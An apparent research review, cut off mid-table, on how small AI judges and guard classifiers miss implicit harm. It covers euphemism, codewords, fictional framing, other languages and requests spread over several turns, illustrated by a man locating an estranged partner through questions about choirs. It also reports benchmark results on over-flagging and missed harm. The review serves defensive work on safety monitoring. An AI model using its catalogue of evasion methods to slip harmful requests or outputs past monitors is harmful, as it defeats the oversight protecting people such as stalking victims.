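# Implicit, contextual and multi-turn harms that small AI judges miss

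## How an AI judge labels harm, and four ways harm can be hidden from it

An AI judge is an AI model that labels or scores another model's replies. Chatbot developers use judges to decide which of two replies does less harm, then train other models on those verdicts. Before 2022, paid human readers did most of this work. AI judges are much cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that comparing two summaries cost about 6 cents with an AI label and 67 cents with a human one, at 2023 prices. Small judges, with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer, cost even less, so a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of labels has good reason to use one.

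Here, "harm" means what *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean, which is both harm to the user and help with a user's harmful aims. Some harm is plain from the words, but a reader has to infer implicit harm because no single word or sentence states it. The open questions about small judges are how much implicit harm they label as safe, and how learning from their labels affects a model.

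### From two replies to a trained model

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built an early version to address harm, and later versions keep its basic structure.

The Anthropic team started with 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and a language model wrote another 140,335. An early copy of the policy (the model in training) answers each prompt twice, choosing its words partly at random so that the two replies differ. The judge then receives the conversation, the replies marked (A) and (B), and an instruction on how to choose. A program reads the probability that the judge assigns to each option, so the judge doesn't have to write anything. The program then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one. The result, say 0.8 and 0.2, is the preference label. In the team's main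 runs, the judge had 52 billion parameters, well above the limit for a small judge.

AI judges make some labeling errors that are unrelated to harm. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest of their three judges picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest. To reduce this bias, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Close pairs also cause errors. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model label pairs of summaries, and it was less accurate on pairs that human readers had been less sure about. Two replies that differ only in a hidden harm are probably close pairs too, but these experiments on summaries didn't test that.

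The labels train a reward model, a second model that gives any single reply a score. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the other reply, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's. If the judge's label is 0.8 for $y_w$ and 0.2 for $y_l$, the total loss is 0.8 times this loss plus 0.2 times the loss with the two replies swapped.

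Then the policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximize as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The judge is no longer used at this stage, so its errors affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

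Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without the reward model. For the policy that maximizes the quantity above, $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the difference between two scores. Substituting this expression into the loss puts it in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the labels can train the policy directly. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a DPO run on a policy with 0.6 billion parameters. The judge gave the same answer twice on 307 of 382 pairs, and only those pairs became labels. The task was prose style, but the method would be the same for harm.

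In another variant, the judge scores each reply as the policy produces it. Lee, Phatale and colleagues asked a judge for a score from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and used the result as the reward for summaries and for helpfulness. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for harm. Its main judge, a commercial model named Jev, returns the probability $p$ that a reply meaningfully helps to cause harm, and the reward on harmful prompts is $1 - p$. Because there is no separate reward model, the policy is trained directly on the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones.

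### What the judge receives

How much of a conversation the judge receives varies widely between systems. Jev gets one user prompt and one reply. The judge in *Constitutional AI* got the whole conversation. The judge used by Lee, Phatale and colleagues did too, up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the reward model trained on its labels took in at most 1,152 tokens, including 128 for the reply. So in a long conversation, the judge could base a label on an early turn that the reward model never received.

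Some judges get written rules. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Lee, Phatale and colleagues gave their judge no rules for harm. They asked it to pick the more harmful of two replies and included two worked examples, about embezzlement and ransomware. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives the judge the full conversation, a written policy and an explicit warning that a reply can look harmless alone but be harmful given earlier turns. *Beyond Creed* (2026) uses a narrower standard that counts a reply as compliance only if it gives the user actionable help, with or without disclaimers. Instructions also vary in tone. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) has versions that address the judge as an experienced safety specialist and plain versions that only name the task.

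All of these instructions are in English. When the reply is in another language, the judge has to apply the English instructions to it, unless the developer first translates the instructions or the reply.

### One request, hidden four ways

Suppose a man wants to find a former partner who has cut off contact and moved away. If he stated his purpose openly, he would write that his ex has blocked him and that he wants her new address so he can turn up there. *STAR-1* (2025), a set of safety training examples, contains a similarly open request from someone who wants to know where witnesses live in order to threaten them.

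**Euphemism and implicit wording** express a harmful meaning in innocent words. The man would like to "reconnect with someone special who has gone a bit quiet" and "surprise her at her new place". For hate speech, *When to Invoke* (2026) lists the usual means as coded language, stereotypes, insinuation and phrasing that depends on context. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts such devices into 11 classes by how a reader recovers the meaning. The man's sentence is a circumlocution, which anyone with some experience of people can work out. A codeword, by contrast, is an ordinary word that a group has given a new meaning, so the reader has to know the convention. Users also replace codewords once outsiders recognize them, so a list of known ones goes out of date.

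**Fictional framing** puts the request inside a story. He asks for a chapter in which a deserted husband tracks down his wife, using a method that would work in real life. *TRACE* (2026) is a scheme for scoring conversations in which a user may be working toward harm. Its instructions rule out lowering a score because of a fictional or academic frame.

**Another language** can hide an openly harmful request from a judge that handles that language poorly. If a user writes the request in Swahili, for example, any Swahili speaker would recognize its purpose at once, but a judge with poor Swahili could miss it.

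**Spreading the request over several turns** means no single message contains it. In his first message, the man writes that his partner of six years has left and asks how other people get through the first months. In the second, he says she has blocked his number and asked their friends to tell him nothing, and he asks whether that is common. In the third, he mentions the town where he has heard she now lives and her lifelong love of choirs, and asks why singing means so much to people. In the fourth, he asks which choirs in that town take new members, and where and when they rehearse.

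Suppose the policy produces two replies to the fourth message. Reply A lists three choirs with their halls and rehearsal evenings. Reply B declines, points out that she has asked for no contact, and offers to talk about the separation instead.

If a judge receives only the fourth message, its input is a newcomer's question about choirs. Reply A answers the question, while reply B refuses because of a woman nobody has mentioned, which looks confused or even insulting. The judge therefore labels A as the better reply. When the input includes all four messages, reply A tells a man where and when to find a woman who is avoiding him, so the judge prefers B. The same model could produce both labels, and the change in input swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the loss above.

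*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) contains test dialogues built on this principle. Two conversations about a picture of a cliff have the same second and third questions, but different first questions. In the first conversation, the user starts by asking where best to push someone off, and in the second, by asking about safety precautions. A model should deflect the later questions in the first conversation and answer them in the second.

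### Three causes of a miss

A miss is a harmful item that the judge passes as safe. When the judge compares two replies, it makes a similar error if it prefers the more harmful one, as with the label for reply A. The errors differ slightly because a comparison only ranks the replies and doesn't establish whether either is harmful. If both had listed the choirs, the judge would still have had to prefer one.

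The judge that chose A lacked information. A more skilled judge would have had the same problem, since any singer new to the town might send that fourth message. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) has a similar case, in which a trainee locksmith and someone who plans to enter a flat while its owner is away ask the same question about picking a lock. Only the opening sentence differs. The missing information cannot always be supplied. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), on hateful picture stories that users build up image by image, notes that only a provider with access to the full session can monitor for them in advance.

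A judge that has all four messages may still lack the ability to connect the blocked number in the second with the rehearsal hall in the fourth, and so choose A. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a similar error in detecting implicit hate, in which cheerful words such as "enjoy" led a model to infer a harmless scene and miss the malice toward a persecuted minority. The automatic chat filter of the streaming site Twitch has a cruder version of the problem, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), because it relies on slurs to identify hate.

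The judge may also make the connection but still pass reply A because it applies a different standard of harm. Rehearsal times are public, so it is debatable whether a list of them is actionable help in the sense of *Beyond Creed*. The same question separates a 3 from a 4 on the scale in *TRACE*, which ends at 5. A conversation gets at least 3 once its turns together show a harmful direction, but 4 only if a natural answer to the current message would have to contain materially harmful content. The choir conversation would probably get a 3. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier (a model fine-tuned to label prompts or replies safe or unsafe), has a middle label, "Controversial". Lee, Moon and colleagues counted that label as safe when they tracked harm during training. If they had counted it as harmful, the same replies could have yielded more misses.

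AI judges can disagree even when they follow the same written standard. In *Beyond Creed*, two large judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, worked with the same instruction and three labels. Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Changing one thing at a time can distinguish these causes. If giving the same judge the earlier turns flips its verdict, the judge had lacked information. If a more capable judge reaches a different verdict from the same text and rules, ability is the more likely cause. If changing only the rules flips the verdict, the cause was the standard. Many experiments change two of these at once. For example, a prompt like the one in *Jagged Judges* adds both the conversation and a warning about escalation, so either could explain a better verdict.

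### Counting misses and false alarms

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the judge flags a harmless item as harmful. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) quotes a real question from a woman who writes that her ex-husband put tracking software on her devices and asks how to find and remove it. A judge could flag her question because it uses the vocabulary of stalking, even though she is the victim.

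Recall is the share of harmful items that the judge flags. The counts below come from an invented example in which human readers have sorted 1,000 replies into harmful and harmless.

| Human label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, openly | 57 | 3 (misses) | 60 |
| Harmful, hidden | 13 | 27 (misses) | 40 |
| Harmless | 18 (false alarms) | 882 | 900 |

The judge agrees with the readers on 952 of 1,000 replies, but it catches only 70 of the 100 harmful ones, a recall of 70%. Its recall is 95% for open harm and 32.5% for hidden harm. Hidden harm is therefore a blind spot, a class of harmful items that the judge misses systematically rather than at random. Neither the overall agreement nor the overall recall would reveal it. A developer could raise recall by having the judge flag replies at a lower level of suspicion, but this would also produce more false alarms,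 some of them on questions like the woman's.

All these figures depend on the first column, because "missed" means missed relative to a reference label, which comes from a person or another AI model. If a second group of readers decided that 10 of the 27 hidden misses were harmless, recall would rise from 70% to 78% without any change in the judge's verdicts.

Disagreement on that scale does occur. Lee, Moon and colleagues had two people label 200 replies from the end of training. Among the replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labeled Unsafe or Controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". By that measure, AI reference labels overstated Jev's confident misses seven- to ninefold. The sample is small (the 95% interval runs from 5% to 23%), and the human labels are also unreliable, with an agreement of only 0.21 between the two annotators. Firoozfar and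 colleagues got 0.85 from their two annotators on a different question, whether a social media post contains coded wording. People may find it much easier to spot disguised content than to agree on whether it is harmful. A recall of 70% against human labels is therefore a different finding from the same recall against an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier.

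## Tests with implicit wording, euphemism and fictional framing

Researchers can measure whether a judge misses implicit harm more often than explicit harm if a dataset marks which harmful sentences are implicit. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, made this comparison for three general-purpose chat models: LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). These models are the size of small judges and, like judges, they labelled text using a written definition of harm. The text came from social media, though, so the results apply only indirectly to judges of chatbot replies.

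### Single sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested models on short texts, mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments, from three existing datasets. The hate speech dataset has 21,480 sentences, of which 38% are hateful, and 87% of the hateful sentences are implicit. The second dataset has 13,240 sentences, a third of them offensive, and the third has 119,675, of which 11% are toxic. About a third of the harmful sentences in each of these two datasets are implicit. Each model received one sentence at a time, with a definition of the harm, four worked examples and an instruction to answer "no" if unsure.

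| Type of harm | Model | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | LLaMA-3 8B | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 69% | 31% |
| Hate speech | Mistral 7B | 98% | 89% | 58% |
| Offensive language | LLaMA-3 8B | 94% | 81% | 58% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 59% | 32% |
| Offensive language | Mistral 7B | 90% | 72% | 46% |
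| Toxic comments | LLaMA-3 8B | 99% | 97% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 88% | 13% |
| Toxic comments | Mistral 7B | 99% | 95% | 30% |

(The last column follows from the precision, recall and share of flagged sentences that Ghorbanpour and Fraser report.)

Every model missed implicit harm 2.7 to 6.6 times as often as explicit harm on every dataset. Qwen2.5 had the largest gap in recall, on offensive language, where it missed 41% of the implicit sentences and 13% of the explicit ones.

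On the full hate speech dataset, where most of the hate is implicit, recall was about 70% to 90%, but precision (the share of flagged sentences that really were hateful) was only 48% to 59%. LLaMA-3 and Mistral flagged about 70% of all the sentences. LLaMA-3 had a recall of 88% on implicit hate, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless sentences. That makes its recall look much less impressive, since a judge could reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

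Precision also depends on how common harm is. LLaMA-3 wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless sentences in the toxic-comment data than in the hate-speech data, but its precision on the toxic-comment data was 28% because only 11% of those comments are toxic. Precision rose to 76% in a sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.

All this happened despite the rule to answer "no" if unsure. Models may give such rules little weight. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges were unlikely to change their verdicts when the safety definition in the prompt differed from the one they had learned in training. Some of the false alarms may also have occurred because the people who originally labeled the comments used a different standard from the prompt, which defines a toxic sentence as any rude, disrespectful, hostile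 or unreasonable text that is likely to make others leave a conversation.

### How a judge can flag too much and still have a blind spot

A model that flags half of all harmless sentences can also overlook harm, because the two errors occur on different sentences. For example, a judge that reacts mainly to the names of religious groups would flag a notice about a mosque's opening hours but pass a landlord's remark that a certain family "would feel more at home in another building".

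Lowering the cutoff at which the judge flags a sentence doesn't remove the problem, because it doesn't change how the judge ranks sentences. If the judge scores many implicit insults as less suspicious than ordinary harmless text, it can still miss them with a low cutoff.

A preference label depends more on how the judge ranks two texts than on its cutoff for flagging them. For a random pair of one implicitly offensive sentence and one harmless sentence, the rates in the table imply that Qwen2.5 would flag only the offensive one 40% of the time, only the harmless one 13% of the time, and give both the same verdict 47% of the time. With an explicitly offensive sentence, the figures are 59%, 4% and 37%, so Qwen2.5 would get the order backwards about three times as often when the offense is implicit. A judge that compares two replies uses probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so it could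 break many of the ties, though not necessarily correctly. Two replies to the same prompt are also more alike than two random sentences, which probably makes them harder to rank.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply the social-science distinction between random and systematic error to AI judges. Random error makes repeated measurements inconsistent, while systematic error biases them in one direction. Over-flagging and a blind spot are both systematic, so a developer can't remove either by running the judge several times and averaging the results. The two errors also push the number of flags in opposite directions, so a judge could flag as many sentences as human readers do and still be wrong about a large share of them.

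### Harmful sentences in longer inputs

Ghorbanpour and Fraser saw something similar when they gave the same three models many sentences at once. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into numbered lists of 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. Harmful text made up between 5% and 50% of a list, and they ran 128 random trials for each combination of settings. At about 30 tokens a sentence, the shortest lists had around 20 sentences and the longest around 200. At the 5% setting, the shortest lists had only one harmful sentence.

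With lists, the models over-flagged much less, and the share of sentences they flagged came close to the true share. Precision on the shorter lists could be higher than for single sentences. But recall was lower than for single sentences, and it fell further as the lists grew. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives the model a better idea of how much harm to expect but too little evidence to tell which sentences are harmful.

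To separate the effect of length from that of rarity, Ghorbanpour and Fraser also kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Both recall and precision fell. In 1,500-token lists where a quarter of the content was harmful, all three models recognized explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm. The models generally found harmful sentences best near the beginning of a list and worst near the end, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets. When they extended the lists to 30,000 tokens for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the share of harmful content appeared to have the same effect.

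These results apply only partly to small judges. Finding every harmful sentence is harder than deciding whether a reply contains any harm, since a judge that finds six out of ten would still flag the whole reply. The drop in recall matters most when a long reply contains only one harmful sentence. The sentences in each list were also unrelated, so the test included no harm that arises from several sentences together, as can happen in a long conversation. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that this might have made the task easier, because the models had no narrative to follow.

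### Euphemism and coded language

The datasets above contain many kinds of implicit harm, whereas tests of coded language isolate the difficulty of recovering a meaning that the writer deliberately disguised.

Some Chinese speakers use coded language in restaurant reviews. A reviewer who writes "newspaper eat" in English means *bào chī*, which sounds like *bù hǎo chī* ("not tasty") said quickly. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contain coded language, and tested five models on them. The models first judged whether a review was coded, with a definition and some examples in the prompt. In a separate task, they predicted the reviewer's star rating. The last three columns below give the mean squared error of those predictions, so lower is better. For the final column, the team replaced each code with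 its plain meaning.

| Model | Precision, finding codes | Recall, finding codes | Star error, uncoded reviews | Star error, coded reviews | Star error, decoded reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 43% | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 35% | 68% | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67% | 92% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

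The two small models missed 57% and 32% of the coded reviews, while the three larger ones missed between 8% and 21%. However, size doesn't determine the kind of error. Qwen2.5 flagged few reviews and was usually right about them, whereas almost two thirds of Llama-3.1's flags were wrong and it still missed a third of the coded reviews. Over-flagging and frequent misses occur together again here, this time on a task unrelated to hate.

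Codes roughly doubled the error in both small models' star predictions. A poor command of Chinese can't fully explain this, because Llama-3.1's error on uncoded reviews was close to Gemini's. Decoding the reviews removed almost two thirds of the extra error for each small model. Wan and colleagues also replaced each coded phrase with a blank marker, which reduced the error from 1.90 to 1.60 for Qwen2.5 and from 1.30 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1. This suggests that the small models interpreted the coded phrases literally. Blanking the phrases increased DeepSeek's error from 0.80 to 1.16, so that model must have extracted some useful meaning from the codes.

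The benchmark tests whether a model can recover a disguised meaning, which a judge must do before it can decide whether the meaning is harmful. It doesn't measure recall for harm. The typical hidden message is a complaint about food, and some codes hide nothing. The most frequent code, which occurs 102 times, is a playful spelling of a common grammatical word, and a safety judge could ignore it. A 7-billion-parameter model that can't decode a complaint about food would probably struggle with a threat in the same kind of code, but the rate of misses could be quite different. Wan and colleagues also found many of the coded reviews by searching for phrases already in a dictionary, so the benchmark probably underrepresents new codes, which may be harder to decode.

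Larger models don't always do well either. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on 800 of the same reviews, about half of them coded. Their reported scores imply that, without a list of coding devices in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about 54% of the coded reviews, GPT-5.4 about 17% and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 11%. Wan and colleagues measured 79% for an earlier DeepSeek model, but they used a different prompt that included examples from their own list of Chinese codes, which may account for much of the gap.

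The English posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected from TikTok and Bluesky are closer to ordinary euphemism. With the same basic prompt, GPT-5.4 found 65% of the posts that contained a circumlocution and 56% of those that gave a familiar word or sign a new meaning. Many of these posts are harmless, since people also use coded wording to discuss sensitive subjects without triggering a moderation filter.

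The vocabulary of extremist forums is closer to what a safety judge has to recognize. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. Sociologists who specialize in these groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum and marked 399 from Stormfront and 1,401 from Incels as signaling membership. The study then tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same task.

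The best model, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for Incels. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only if both are. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones from the same family. When the prompt included posts that used the word, most models' recall rose but their precision fell, perhaps because the prompt also named the forum and so linked every word in it to the group.

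Even the 80% score partly reflects spelling, because Incels users build hundreds of words from a few parts, such as the ending "-cel", that a model can recognize without knowing what the words mean. When de Kock and colleagues excluded 570 such words, the best score fell to 71.0%.

They also asked Llama-3.3 to define words that the experts had confirmed. With only a general description of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With fuller instructions and ten sample posts, it correctly defined 90.3% of the Incels terms and 73.5% of the Stormfront terms. Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to guess from a sentence. More text can also mislead a model, as with one transphobic meme for which all ten sample posts used the word in its ordinary sense.

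When Llama-3.3 paraphrased one post, it turned a slang term for suicide into "forming romantic relationships". A judge that made this mistake would have no reason to flag the post. De Kock and colleagues think developers may contribute to the problem by removing toxic text from training data. This makes a model less likely to produce such text, but it could also leave the model unable to recognize it. Knowing the slang still wouldn't be enough to judge harm, because members of these forums also use it in harmless conversations.

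### Fiction and role-play

Unlike a euphemism, which removes a cue that the text is harmful, a fictional frame adds a cue that it is harmless, and the harmful part may be in plain words. When it is, the judge only has to decide whether the frame changes what a reader could do with the text, which depends on the kind of harm. A threat between characters threatens no real person, but a working method for finding someone who has moved away works equally well if a character explains it. A judge that passes everything framed as fiction will therefore miss the method, and one that always ignores the frame will flag a lot of crime fiction.

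In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how a narrative style affects four guard classifiers. They took 100 chatbot replies, half of which human annotators had labeled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one to sound like a story while keeping its meaning. People then labeled the stories without seeing the old labels. The new labels all matched the old ones, so the rewriting hadn't changed which replies people considered harmful. In the table, misses are out of 50 harmful replies and false alarms are out of 50 harmless ones.

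| Guard classifier | Misses, original | Misses, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, 13B | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Three of the four models missed more harm in the stories. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that the narrative style made them less likely to flag anything, harmful or not. LLaMA Guard 3 shifted slightly in the opposite direction, with its false alarms rising from six to nine, or 18% of the harmless stories.

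Other changes of style had smaller effects. Bullet points changed each classifier's number of misses by at most one. In a formal news style, only the HarmBench classifier got noticeably worse, with 12 misses instead of 6. It is also the only one of the four above the size limit for a small judge, so small size can't explain its large drop on stories.

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of these changes. It fell by only two points for both WildGuard (93% to 91%) and LLaMA Guard 3 (92% to 90%), although WildGuard was missing more harmful replies and LLaMA Guard 3 was flagging more harmless ones. With only 50 replies of each kind, the smaller changes are uncertain. WildGuard missed five more harmful replies, and LLaMA Guard 3 raised three more false alarms. The increases of 12 and 10 misses for the other two models are more convincing.

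The experiment covers only part of the problem of fictional framing. The language model rewrote existing replies as stories that no user had requested. In a real case, the user's request sets up the fiction, and the judge may receive an explanation such as "this is for my novel" along with the reply. The harmless stories were also rewritten chatbot replies, taken from a set built for comparing safety judges. They are therefore weak evidence of how often a guard classifier would flag an ordinary thriller or war story, where violence is part of the plot.

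Matched prompts could test the effect of the fictional frame. In the example of the man looking for his former partner, one pair of prompts would ask for a working way to find her, once openly and once as a chapter of a novel. A second pair would ask about his obsession without asking for a method, again once as a plain question and once as a chapter. If human readers agree that the method makes a reply harmful, a good judge should flag replies that contain it in both versions of the first pair and pass the replies to the second. Flagging the method in the open version but passing it in the chapter would show that the fictional frame had misled the judge, while flagging the harmless chapter would show that the judge was reacting to the theme. The test needs both pairs because a judge that flagged every story about a stalker would get a perfect score on the harmful stories.

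## Tests with harm spread over several turns

Euphemism and fictional framing disguise harm within a single message. A user can also split a harmful request across several messages that are each harmless on their own, as the man asking about choirs did. A judge can correctly pass each of his messages and then wrongly conclude that the conversation is safe because every turn was.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of this failure. Let $g(t_i)$ be a risk score between 0 and 1 for turn $i$ (one user message and the reply to it), based on that turn alone, and let $\tau$ be the score at which a judge flags a turn. A conversation $S$ fits the definition if it is harmful as a whole and

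$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad\text{but}\quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1\ldots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

Here $G$ is a score that also uses the earlier turns, and $\theta$ is its cutoff. Even the most suspicious turn stays below the judge's cutoff when scored alone, but some score that uses the history crosses its own cutoff. The condition on $G$ excludes conversations in which the user's purpose never comes up. If the man had never mentioned his former partner, more context wouldn't have helped the judge.

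Lowering $\tau$ is a poor remedy because false alarms add up over a conversation. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns would flag at least one turn in about 15% of harmless eight-turn conversations and 38% of harmless 24-turn conversations.

### Last turn, full transcript or running score

A developer can give the judge only the last turn, give it the full transcript, or keep a running summary or score of the earlier turns.

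Judging only the last turn takes the least compute, and the amount doesn't grow with the conversation, but it can't detect harm that depends on an earlier turn. Some developers judge the last few turns instead, which helps only if those turns include the message that reveals the harm.

The full transcript contains everything the user has written, but long transcripts take a lot of computation to process. Most language models compare every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, calculate that 24 turns of 256 tokens require almost 38 million comparisons in each layer. The judge also has to find the relevant turns in a longer text, and the small models in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests missed more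 harmful sentences as their inputs grew.

A judge that receives the full transcript may assess only part of it. According to *LLaVAShield* (2025), the 12-billion-parameter guard classifier Llama Guard 4 assesses only the last speaker, so checking both the user and the assistant takes two calls.

Condensing conversations can reduce the compute needed to check them. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained guard classifiers on conversations condensed into a single short prompt. The best version flagged 93.8% of the attacks in a benchmark while using 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. The 93.8% covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless conversations the classifier would flag.

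Mishra and colleagues built a running score from three signals: how far the conversation has moved from the user's first stated aim, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and how quickly the assistant's refusals are becoming rarer. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful conversation gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A weighted sum of the signals reached only about 0.60 on their own artificial conversations. A small trained model that combined the signals reached 0.919 on attacks written by people.

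On the same human-written attacks, two very small guard classifiers were tested with the full transcript. Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) scored 0.997, and Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) scored 0.695. A running score therefore isn't always better than a small judge with the transcript, but the choice of judge matters a great deal. The 0.997 may overstate how well Qwen3Guard detects attacks. The attacks came from a set of adversarial prompts and the harmless conversations from ordinary chats, so a judge could do well just by recognizing sensitive topics.

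Mishra and colleagues did remove a worse flaw from the original set, in which every attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one. A program could have scored a perfect 1.0 by counting messages.

### The same objective, at once and in stages

In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested whether assistants give harmful answers when a user splits up a request, which is a separate question from whether judges notice the harm. They took harmful requests from existing benchmarks and kept or rewrote those that naturally divide into at least three stages and aim at something usable, such as a plan against a particular target, rather than general information. A language model then played the user and worked through the stages, about four per scenario, adapting each message to the assistant's last reply.

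Guo and colleagues compared these conversations with a single message that stated the whole objective, using 132 scenarios. The share of harmful outcomes rose from 9.9% with the single message to 86.4% in conversation for Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), from 0.8% to 42.4% for Qwen3 (4 billion), and from zero to 14.4% for GPT-5-mini. Writing four replies instead of one gives an assistant more chances to produce something harmful, but that explains only part of the increase. If each reply had carried the same risk as the single answer, Llama-3.1's rate would have been about 35%.

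These figures measure how assistants respond, not how well judges detect harm. They also depend on a small judge, because the replies were labelled by WildGuard, the 7-billion-parameter guard classifier that missed more harm in stories. If it also misses harm that builds up over several turns, the true rates are higher.

Guo and colleagues then added guard classifiers to the conversations. Each classifier received the full history at every turn. In the setup shown below, it checked the user's message before Llama-3.1 replied. If it raised a flag, a warning was added to the assistant's instructions. The last row shows TrajSafe, a monitor they trained for this task.

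| Safeguard | Turns flagged, malicious users | Turns flagged, benign users | Malicious conversations with a harmful outcome | Benign conversations with a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 7% | 61% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 60% | 10% | 52% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 76% | 23% | 30% | 55% |
| TrajSafe, 3B | 40% | 5% | 10% | 12% |

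The larger guard classifiers flagged more turns from both kinds of user. The share of flagged turns doesn't measure recall, because some of a malicious user's messages are harmless openers and each warning changes the rest of the conversation. Llama Guard 3 flagged half of the malicious users' turns, but 61% of their conversations ended in harm. The flags may have come too late, or Llama-3.1 may have ignored the warnings.

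TrajSafe did better with only 3 billion parameters. Training rewarded it for staying silent with benign users and for intervening only once or twice with malicious ones. It can also ask about the user's purpose or steer the assistant toward a safer answer, so its success may not come only from better detection. It also worked on scenarios from a different benchmark, where it reduced Llama-3.1's rate of harmful outcomes from 73% to 15%.

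### Finding the turn at which a conversation becomes harmful

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges more directly, using simulated conversations with AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. The harms included control, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 84% were still safe after the companion's first reply.

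Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the finished conversations and identified the first harmful reply in each. Liao and colleagues then made a safe test item that stopped one reply earlier and an unsafe one that included the harmful reply. A judge saw all the earlier turns and had to recognize when the conversation became harmful. The test had 528 unsafe and 329 safe items. The rates below follow from Liao and colleagues' reported accuracy and F1 scores.

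| Judge | Recall | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 23% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 47% | 33% |
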